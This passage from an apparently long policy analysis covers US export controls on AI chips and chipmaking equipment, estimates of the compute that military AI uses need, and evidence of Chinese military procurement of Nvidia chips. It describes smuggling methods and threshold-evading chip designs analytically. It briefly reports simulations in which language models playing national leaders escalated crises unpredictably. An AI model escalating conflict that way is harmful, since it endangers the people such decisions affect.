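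To put the definition into practice, they propose live benchmarks, tests that researchers keep running and updating as the technology improves. Each would specify the data, the measure of success, the operating conditions and the hardware. A military benchmark might measure how well a model finds targets when its camera is degraded, or whether a group of drones completes its task despite jamming and losses. Chipmakers would have to provide new hardware for testing before they could get an export licence, and companies with large datasets would have to supply samples. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would design the tests, and a secure national computing facility would host them. If researchers found that a cluster of mid-range chips could discover software vulnerabilities automatically, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds.

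Officials would learn much more from such tests about what a given chip makes possible, but they could not act on every result. If researchers showed that a $249 board can recognise tanks, acting on that result would mean controlling a product that students buy. The proposal also encourages academics to develop the best algorithms they can for dangerous tasks, and without strict secrecy this could spread the capabilities that the tests are meant to contain.

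### Surveillance and targeting

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker made a similar criticism earlier, in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They objected that the debate on AI and national security focused on whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and neglected intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, for which armies already used AI. In their view, the 10²⁶ threshold effectively exempted the general-purpose models then in military use, since almost no model had reached it in 2024. It also missed models built for a single military task.

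Their main examples are the Israeli systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which relied on personal data and, they write, facilitated a significant civilian death toll in Gaza. They therefore propose controls on data. Developers would remove personal information from the training data of commercial models, and governments would extend their limits on exporting bulk personal data to models trained on it. Without these controls, they argue, an adversary could use a commercial model to watch and target the people in its training data, or extract their personal information through ordinary queries.

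The Israeli examples support the criticism better than they support the remedy. As Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge, none of the three systems is a general-purpose commercial model, so removing personal data from commercial training data would not have stopped them. A state can also collect personal data on a population itself. Khlaaf and colleagues also concede that no known method reliably prevents existing models from leaking personal data.

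Both papers weaken the case for training thresholds more than the case for chip controls, because a model trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP can still need many chips to run once thousands of people use it.

### Where more compute helps

The best evidence that large models matter in war comes from the US military's Maven Smart System. Steckler, who has served as an Army aviation officer, cites a US intelligence official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. The military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day, so the figure of 5,000 seems to describe capacity, not actual strikes. The fivefold gain in speed is still hard to dismiss, although it doesn't show whether the targets were correct, and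 Steckler points out that the faster bombing did not bring strategic success.

Running a large language model for a headquarters takes much more compute than training the detector, though not a vast amount. A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the model has 100 billion active parameters and 10,000 analysts each process a million tokens a day, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP a day, more than 200 times the compute used to train the detector. If the analysts spread their work evenly over the day, about 80 H100s running at 30% of their peak could serve them. At 10%, which may be more realistic for generating text, it would take about 230.

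A large state can find that many chips even under strict controls. It would need far more if each analyst directed a team of AI agents that worked around the clock, and the PLA's requests for accelerators suggest it wants more than the minimum. Compute already limits some intelligence work in Ukraine. CSIS reports that the defence ministry's system for reviewing recorded drone footage handles only the hardest videos, such as those from high altitude, because automated analysis uses so much compute.

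Cyber operations probably gain the most from the strongest models. The models that alarmed the US government in June 2026, Mythos and Fable, were among the most capable available, although Gupta and Reddie list cyber operations among the uses possible on less restricted hardware. An attacker searching a large amount of code would also want to run many copies of a model at once. Since open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, a shortage of chips is more likely to delay a rival's cyber capabilities than to prevent them.

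Simulation can use up computing power in the same way. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments by other researchers in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. A military staff that used such simulations to compare plans would have to run each one many times, because a single run would show little about what usually happens.

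Even drones would benefit from better chips. Steckler reports that the best object detectors on small devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, and that models able to reason are far too slow to make decisions in battle. A drone that must tell a wrecked vehicle from a working one, or a soldier from a civilian, may need more compute than today's cheap boards provide.

### Does compute track risk more closely in military AI?

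Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, hypothesize that compute is more closely correlated with specific risks in military applications than in AI generally. If they are right, the case for treaty limits on compute would be stronger.

No one has tested the hypothesis. Fujimoto and Benz call for experiments on how compute affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning, but offer no data of their own. They argue for limiting compute only in military systems mainly because this would spare civilian innovation. That benefit makes the hypothesis attractive as policy but is not evidence for it.

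Dangerous military AI may need a lot of computing power for some uses but not for others. In Ukraine, small models for target recognition already do a great deal of damage. Strategic planning is more likely to need large models, because it draws on general knowledge and reasoning that improve with scale. Weak models can also be dangerous, as when a poorly trained detector mistakes a bus for an army truck, and better models are not always safer. Fujimoto and Benz cite a study of twelve newer language models in which better reasoning did not reduce catastrophic behaviour in simulations. A good test would give models of different sizes the same military tasks and measure both their successes and their errors, much like the benchmarks Gupta and Reddie propose.

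### Controlling cheap chips

If cheap boards are enough for drones, a government could try to control the boards themselves. But Nvidia's products keep turning up in Russian weapons, even though the company stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) gives figures from Ukraine's public database of foreign parts recovered from these weapons. On 13 November 2026, the database held 6,377 component records and 214 entries for weapons. Nine of the component records list Nvidia as the manufacturer, and they cover seven kinds of weapon, including Lancet and Shahed-type drones and the S-71M cruise missile. The records do not show how many chips Russia obtained.

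The Russian S-71M missile is the clearest failure of chip controls. Nvidia released the Jetson module found in it a year after the company left Russia, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* reports that markings catalogued by Ukrainian intelligence indicate the manufacturer packaged the processor as recently as October 2025. Nvidia responded that many resellers offer used Jetsons. Another Russian weapon, the V2U attack drone, carries a Jetson Orin inside a Chinese-built computer, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. That module costs $249, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*.

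Small boards are much easier to hide than a data centre. TechSpot reports that smugglers relabel the hardware as consumer gadgets and send it in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore and Turkey. US investigators estimated that about $17 million worth of Nvidia hardware reached Russia this way in 2023. That would have bought about 68,000 modules at $249 each, though some of the money surely went on other products and smugglers' mark-ups. Investigators usually learn of a breach after the weapon has been used, when they take apart the wreckage. They may then be able to trace a serial number to a distributor.

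Controls could still do some good. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that Western components gave the Russian Lancet-3 advanced targeting capabilities it would otherwise have lacked. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026), by the end of November 2026 US officials were considering tighter export rules for Jetson boards but had not decided which models to include, if any. Drone makers that had to switch from Jetson would spend time and money revising and testing their software, and Chinese alternatives may be slower.

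Cutting off the supply of the board in the example would probably not stop production for long. The detector needs only a few trillion operations a second, so a slower board may be good enough. RUSI (2025), a London defence think tank, finds that China dominates the production of older-generation chips and sensors for small drones, and that the flow of drone components to Russia is growing. Export rules based on chip performance thresholds are little help here, because a threshold low enough to cover these boards would also cover large numbers of civilian products.

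### Military uses by compute needed

The estimates below are ordered roughly from least compute to most. The last column gives a judgement about a state that restricts a rival.

| Use | Training | Running | Could chip controls restrict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target recognition and final approach on a drone | About 10¹⁹ FLOP, or hours on one accelerator | One small board or module, for about $250–300 | Hardly |
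| Target lists drawn from personal data | Unknown, but narrow models can do it | Unknown | Probably little, since data matters more |
| Analysis of drone footage | Small for each specialised model | Servers, growing with the hours of video | Somewhat, by forcing an army to ration its use |
| Language model for headquarters staff | Little if the army adapts a finished model | About 80–230 accelerators for 10,000 analysts | Little for a large state |
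| Simulated crises with language models | Little if the army adapts a finished model | Grows with the number of runs | Somewhat |
| Cyber operations with the strongest models | Among the largest training runs | Grows with the number of copies | Most of all, but mainly by delay |

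## How do export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment work?

Only a few companies can do the hardest steps in making an advanced AI chip, and nearly all of them are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands. This gives the United States and its partners a way to slow the Chinese military's work on large models without first finding its data centres. They can require an export licence for the chips, the machines that make them and several intermediate products, and then deny it.

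### The supply chain, step by step

The first step in making an AI accelerator is designing it. American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design the leading ones, but Huawei and Cambricon design capable accelerators in China, so design skill is hardly a bottleneck. Design software is closer to one, because three firms dominate the market: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which has a German parent but is based largely in the United States. Since August 2022, companies have needed an American licence to export software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a newer type. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the present controls on AI chips, explains why these transistors have military uses. They let chips run 50% faster than an older type does, and they withstand radiation,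 which makes them suitable for defence satellites. In May 2025 the US government told all three firms that they needed licences to sell to China, but it withdrew the order in early July.

The chipmaker then needs machines to print the design on silicon. Only ASML makes lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. It has never shipped one to China, because the Dutch government has withheld the licence since 2019. ASML and the Japanese firm Nikon make advanced machines of the previous generation, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their licensing of these in 2023 under American pressure. A factory also needs machines that etch, deposit and inspect thin layers of material. The main suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

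Only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States make processors at the most advanced level. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is some years behind but makes accelerators for Huawei on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Under the controls, American suppliers need a licence to equip a Chinese factory that makes processors of the 16/14-nanometre generation or later, or memory chips past similar limits. Foundries outside China, which make chips to other companies' designs, also need a licence to supply controlled accelerators to Chinese customers.

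An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it, although the Chinese firm CXMT is trying to catch up. The United States has controlled HBM exports since December 2024. This is one of the tighter controls, because a fast processor with slow memory sits idle much of the time.

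Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one component. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips, and Samsung, Intel, Taiwan's ASE and the American firm Amkor can do some of it. American rules also rely on packagers to check chips. Since January 2025, a foundry has had to presume that an advanced chip for an unvetted designer is a controlled data-centre chip. One way to rebut the presumption is for an approved packager to confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the government narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption in November 2026, depending on where the designer or its parent company has its headquarters.

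Dozens of firms can assemble the servers, including Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan, Dell and Supermicro in the United States, and Lenovo and Inspur in China. A server needs a licence if it contains a controlled chip. But servers pass through many resellers, so at this stage concentration in the supply chain no longer helps much with enforcement.

### The legal tools

The basic tool is the licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists controlled goods, software and technology and decides which destinations require a licence for each. In 2022 it added advanced AI chips and computers that contain them to the list. A control's strictness also depends heavily on how officials review applications. Under a presumption of denial they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, while under case-by-case review they weigh each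 application on its merits. A government can therefore loosen a control considerably by changing the review policy, without taking anything off the list.

Other controls depend on the buyer or the purpose. Exporters need a licence to supply organisations on the Entity List, even with goods that others may buy freely. In 2022, BIS tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including four that it had linked in 2015 to supercomputers for nuclear weapons work. The military end-user rule requires a licence for a range of goods when the exporter knows they are going to the armed forces of China, Russia or a few other countries, or to a company that supports those forces. End-use rules apply to purposes such as building a supercomputer in China.

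A buyer on a restricted list can evade the controls by setting up a new company that isn't listed. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed organisations, but it suspended the change that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

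Exporters often cannot tell whether a buyer is working for the military. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in 2022 that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, had weakened controls that depend on what the exporter knows. It therefore required a licence for advanced chips going to anyone in China. A countrywide control is much easier to apply because an inspector needs to know only the chip and its destination, but it places the same restriction on a Chinese hospital as on a PLA laboratory.

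These tools would achieve little if they covered only goods that leave the United States, since TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends American jurisdiction to a good made abroad if the good is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. The rule applies only to specified products and, in some versions, only to specified destinations or buyers.

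Suppose a Chinese company designs an accelerator with American software and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan that uses American etching machines. If the chip exceeds the performance threshold, the foundry needs an American licence to send it to China, even though the chip never enters the United States. Under the 2022 rule, the Chinese company also needs a licence to send its blueprints to the foundry. BIS has little leverage over the designer but a lot over the foundry, which depends on American machines, spare parts and engineers. The rule works best against companies with a lot to lose, and small trading companies in third countries usually have much less at stake.

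### The performance formula

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by a score called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. Manufacturers usually count each such step as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length. An A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. With 8-bit numbers it performs 624 trillion, and the result is the same. If the results differ, the highest one counts. Exporters must leave out the higher speeds that makers advertise for data with many zeros.

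A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. Chips fall into the top tier, which faces the strictest control, in either of two cases:

- TPP is 4,800 or more.
- TPP is 1,600 or more and performance density is 5.92 or more.

A lower tier covers data-centre chips that are not in the top tier and have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Under the 2023 rule, exporters could send these chips to civilian buyers in China if they notified BIS first and it did not object within 25 days.

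| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | About 6.0 | Top |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | About 2.9 | Neither |
| H200 | About 989 trillion | About 15,800 | About 19 | Top |

The density threshold makes it harder to replace one large chip with several small ones. If Nvidia split the A100 design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be about 6.0, which would keep it in the top tier. Splitting the design into four would put each chip below 1,600 and outside the controls, but a data centre would then need four times as many chips and extra wiring to connect them.

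Companies can also design chips to fall just below any fixed threshold. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia sold China the A800, an A100 with slower links. BIS dropped the link speed from the test in 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which falls 32 points of TPP below the lower tier and also falls short on density.

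The H20 also shows a weakness in the formula, because TPP measures how fast a chip does arithmetic but not how fast it reads from memory. To write one token for a single user, a model with 50 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, must read about 50 gigabytes from memory. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, enough for at most 80 tokens a second. The H100 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic but reads only about 3,350 gigabytes a second, enough for at most 67 tokens. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, but the H20 is still better at running language models than its TPP suggests. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence after all. The government began granting them that August.

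The cheap boards in drones fall far below the thresholds. The $249 version of the Jetson Orin has a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 270. The rule also does not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

### What the rules were meant to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It asserted that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. It also cited the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Most of these uses need large computers, so the controls suited their stated purpose fairly well.

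The October 2023 revision focused more on AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security had learned that chips just below the old limits could train models nearly as well as the controlled ones, and that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It changed the thresholds and extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, though it presumed approval for many of them. The uses it feared included unmanned combat systems, battlefield awareness, automatic target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks. Chip controls restrict some of these uses much better than others, since target recognition can run on a small computer board.

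The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have set up a worldwide licensing system and limited how much computing power most countries could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security based it on the national security risks of advanced AI models with both civilian and military uses, and the White House warned specifically of weapons of mass destruction and offensive cyber operations. Earlier controls were meant to keep chips from a rival's military, and this rule was also meant to influence where the world built its large data centres. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

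President Trump's decision of 8 December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China also covered AMD's MI325X and carried a 25% fee for the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips exported to China that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. The MI325X is just within them, at about 20,900 and 6,000, and Nvidia's newer B200 is well over both.

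Sellers must meet several conditions:

- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.
- Sales to China must not delay orders from customers in the United States or take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
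- The chips must not go to a prohibited military user or use.

The cap on H200 exports to China is a share of American purchases, so it grows with American demand. If American customers bought a million H200s, China could receive 500,000, about fifty times the number needed to train a model using 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

The official rationale had changed as well. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) statement that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The 2026 rule addresses military use mainly through its last two conditions, which rely on sellers and Chinese buyers to keep the chips from the PLA. In 2022, BIS had adopted a control on the whole country because it thought exporters could no longer reliably tell military from civilian buyers. BIS did not explain in the 2026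 rule why they now can. Screening could still stop an openly military buyer, but a civilian company that later does work for the PLA is much harder to catch.

As of December 2026, the H200 path is open only for exports from the United States to users in China. BIS still presumes it will deny licences for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' sites abroad. Morrison Foerster reports that the interim final rule of November 2026 formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, and restricted renting chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centres. The interim rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers.

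### Why controls on equipment may last longer

Controls on finished chips have to work for every shipment and every new model. An accelerator fits in a suitcase, works for any buyer and needs little help from its maker. By contrast, an EUV machine weighs well over 100 tonnes and costs around $200 million, and ASML ships only a few dozen a year, to a handful of customers it knows well. A smuggler who got one to China would still need ASML's engineers to install it and its spare parts to keep it running.

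Governments can restrict the servicing of chipmaking equipment after it is sold, but they mostly lack such control over chips. The 2022 rule also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. American equipment makers soon withdrew staff from some Chinese factories. A factory can keep running without them for a while, but repairing its machines and reducing defects becomes harder.

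Blocking the sale of a lithography machine denies the buyer every chip that the machine would have printed over a working life of ten years or more, whereas blocking a shipment of chips denies only the chips in that shipment. The machine is also harder to replace than a chip design. ASML and its suppliers took about two decades to develop EUV lithography, which uses mirrors and lasers that few other firms can make.

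Equipment controls act slowly and do nothing about machines already in place. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC used deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines to make 7-nanometre-generation chips by printing some layers several times, which costs more and spoils more chips. The timing of controls therefore matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the abrupt start of its 2022 rule, arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts. Dutch and Japanese controls on DUV machines did not come into force until the summer of 2023, and Chinese factories bought heavily in the meantime.

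Equipment controls also require more countries to cooperate than chip controls do. The United States can restrict Nvidia alone, but for lithography it depends on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies lose the sales. China accounted for more than a third of the Dutch company ASML's revenue in 2024. The United States could use the foreign direct product rule against ASML, whose machines contain American parts, but in December 2024 it exempted the Netherlands and Japan from a new version of the rule covering chipmaking equipment because both had their own controls. As long as the allies cooperate, there is a strong case for prioritizing equipment controls, especially for a government that wants to limit a rival's computing power over a decade and not just next year.

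### Whose armed forces the controls restrict

These controls restrict other countries' militaries but not those of the countries that impose them. The Pentagon needs no export licence to buy accelerators from an American supplier for use at home, because nothing is exported. For shipments abroad, American export rules contain an exception for US government agencies. Under the H200 conditions, sales to China may not delay American buyers' orders. Dutch export licences for lithography machines do not limit how the Dutch army uses AI.

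Friendly countries' armed forces are mostly exempt from the controls too. The 2023 rule exempted most American allies and Israel, so under that rule the Israeli army could import top-tier accelerators for any purpose without a licence.

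## Have chip controls slowed military AI, and how long can they last?

Four years after the United States restricted exports of its best AI chips, Chinese military units still ask for them by name in public tenders. Researchers rely mostly on such procurement records, which are much better evidence of which chips the PLA wants than of how many it has.

### Two routes to the PLA

McFaul and Bresnick, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe two ways in which American computing power reaches the Chinese military. A Chinese company can train a model on American chips and the PLA can then adopt the model, or the PLA can obtain the chips itself. Their April 2026 article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, draws on thousands of AI-related documents that the PLA published over three years.

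Their examples of the first route mostly involve DeepSeek. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests were to use DeepSeek for commanding a group of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda and "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and other large models and carry out attacks on its own. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, so McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's commercial laboratories would also slow the PLA. That seems right, although a delay would matter more for the cyber range than for the translation system.

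On the second route, McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. Two months later another request was for a server with H20s for simulation. Earlier, in July 2024, a unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer V100 or A100 chips.

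Sixteen H100s running at 30% of their peak speed would take about 625 years to train a large model using 10²⁶ FLOP. But they could train the target detector described earlier in about half an hour, and they have far more memory than the two language models need. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, so the laboratory probably wanted to adapt the models or run several copies. Small purchases like this can therefore help the PLA train narrow models and adapt or run finished ones. Controls on large training runs affect the PLA mainly through the companies whose models it adopts.

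Outsiders cannot easily check these examples. In an earlier study from the same series, Probasco and colleagues did not cite individual documents because the material was sensitive and no longer online. McFaul and Bresnick also acknowledge that they cannot tell how many American chips the PLA uses, and that many of the documents require Chinese technology.

### From request to delivery

Headlines about PLA procurement often treat tenders, contract awards and deliveries as the same thing. A tender shows only that a unit wants a chip, and an award shows that a supplier has promised one. The control has failed only if the chip arrives.

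The largest count comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 name a particular accelerator. The A100 appears in 177 of these and the A800 in 70, which together make up nearly half, while the H100 appears in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers come from every major branch of the PLA and include operational units, such as a cyber unit that wanted A100-class servers that could run a password-cracking program.

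The evidence in The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* is weaker than its title suggests. The article notes that the records do not show whether controlled chips ever reached the military. Some of the records may also predate the controls, since the dataset begins in 2019. The 70 records for the A800 come from the year or so when Nvidia could legally sell that chip in China, although the separate rule on military buyers could still apply.

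Some records show awarded contracts rather than just requests. The National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015, awarded a contract of about 396 million yuan ($55 million) for a cluster of 474 computers. In 2022 Sitonholy, then an Nvidia partner, won a contract to supply accelerators to a PLA cyber unit in Guangdong. Nobody has shown that it delivered them, but in 2024 the US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation.

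Contract awards by universities and research institutes are easier to trace. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* that these institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. It also found that buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products and that regional resellers handled the sales.

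These purchases are better evidence that chips get past the controls than that the PLA benefits. A telecommunications institute under a civilian ministry bought four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS flags the university because it has supplied a design institute owned by a state shipbuilder, a fairly distant connection to the PLA.

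The PLA's own notices often show only a plan to buy, not an awarded contract. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) describes a January 2025 notice that the PLA's logistics department intended to buy a server with eight H100s. The department asked for "genuine licensed products", which an American exporter could hardly have supplied. By contrast, a research institute in Guangdong had already awarded a contract for ten H100s in April 2024.

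The strongest case has both a military connection and a recorded purchase. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s in October 2026 for about $123,000. The university researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. It bought these chips for its management school, but its cybersecurity school had awarded two contracts in January for access to servers with eight H200s each.

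Those rented H200s probably did not come through the legal channel. Washington eased its policy only that month, and in July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). But the servers may have been outside China. Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. This makes delivery more likely in all these cases but does not prove it.

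| Source | Records examined | Main finding | Stage the evidence reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of PLA documents over three years | Hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware | Mostly requests |
| WireScreen | More than 3,800 military and government records, 2019–2025 | More than 540 name a chip model | Requests and some awards |
| C4ADS | University and institute contracts, July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 restricted chips | Mostly awards |
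| Baptista | 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 | Military-linked universities bought or rented Nvidia chips | Recorded purchases and rentals |

### Measuring the delay

None of these datasets shows what the PLA would have had without controls, because none includes a comparable army that could buy chips freely. The number of requests is a poor guide to the controls' effect. It can rise because the PLA wants more AI or because a unit is repeating a failed tender, and it can fall because units have switched to Chinese chips or stopped naming American ones in public. The datasets also exclude classified purchases.

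WireScreen has the best evidence of a slowdown. Its records include failed tenders and suppliers who ran short, and John Costello, who wrote its report, concludes that the controls raised the cost of acquisition at every stage. Some of this would have happened anyway, since buyers everywhere struggled to get Nvidia's chips when demand jumped in 2023. A better test would compare controlled chips with similar uncontrolled ones before and after each rule. If tender failures or prices rose more for the controlled chips, the difference would roughly measure the controls' effect. WireScreen may have enough records for such a test.

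Estimates of smuggling cover the whole Chinese market, not just the PLA. The Wire China cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that around 140,000 American chips were smuggled into China in 2024, providing up to 40% of the compute used to train AI models. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022, and Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

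These numbers measure different things. Some of the million may have been sold legally, because Nvidia was allowed to sell its downgraded chips to China for part of that period. The TSMC chips went to Huawei, so they reflect a failure of the control on foundries, not the control on Nvidia. But the methods of diversion are similar. Goods pass through resellers or newly created companies, a civilian institution places the order, or an American chip arrives inside a Chinese-branded server.

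If the PLA received 1% of the estimated 140,000 chips in this trade, it would have 1,400. That is about six times the number needed to run a large language model for 10,000 headquarters analysts, even on the less efficient of the earlier assumptions. Controls that halved the national supply could still leave the armed forces with enough chips for such a system, especially if the government gave them priority.

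### Does the PLA need American chips?

Nvidia argues that the PLA does not rely on its products. A spokesperson told The Wire China that it was silly to suggest that the PLA depended on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", because China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made a similar argument about security, saying that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips.

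Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, and the procurement records contradict part of it. PLA units keep requesting American chips, so they must have some use for them. The contract for 474 computers also involves far more than a few dozen chips, if those computers contain American accelerators and the supplier delivered them. But the units may not depend on Nvidia's chips. A PLA laboratory may prefer them because its engineers know the software, and still be able to manage with Huawei's.

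Chinese AI chips trail American ones in quality and, by a wider margin, in quantity. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that a commission that advises Congress on China found in November that Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan chips still trailed the best from Nvidia and AMD. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) cites a report that Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. This figure excludes Huawei's older models and other Chinese makers, so the national total is higher.

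Even so, 750,000 chips would cover many military uses. If each chip does a quarter of the work of an H100, which is a cautious guess, the language model for 10,000 analysts would need about 920 chips, or roughly 0.1% of the year's output. Serving a million people would take about 92,000, or 12%, and the PLA would begin to compete seriously with Chinese companies for chips. Nvidia is therefore probably right about most of what the PLA runs today, though "millions to spare" is hard to reconcile with the shortages Chinese companies face.

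Its argument does not address the other route, in which the PLA can benefit from American chips without buying them by using models that DeepSeek or Alibaba trained. Chinese developers released 130 language models between 2017 and 2024 and trained over 90% of them on Western hardware, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in The Wire China. Chinese companies are trying to change this. Zhipu recently released a model that it trained on domestic chips, and Chinese officials have told laboratories to run their finished models on Chinese hardware. Bresnick expects the companies to keep using American chips for training and other demanding work, at least in the short term.

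The controls have probably affected the PLA most by making it harder for Chinese companies to train better models. This effect is smaller than one might expect from the shortage of chips. American companies produce vastly more computing capacity, yet the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months in cyber skills, partly because of smuggled chips, rented chips, distillation and better algorithms. Without any controls the gap might be even smaller, or China might be ahead, but this lag is a better measure of what the PLA has lost than the number of missing chips.

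### Rare earths, magnets and drone parts

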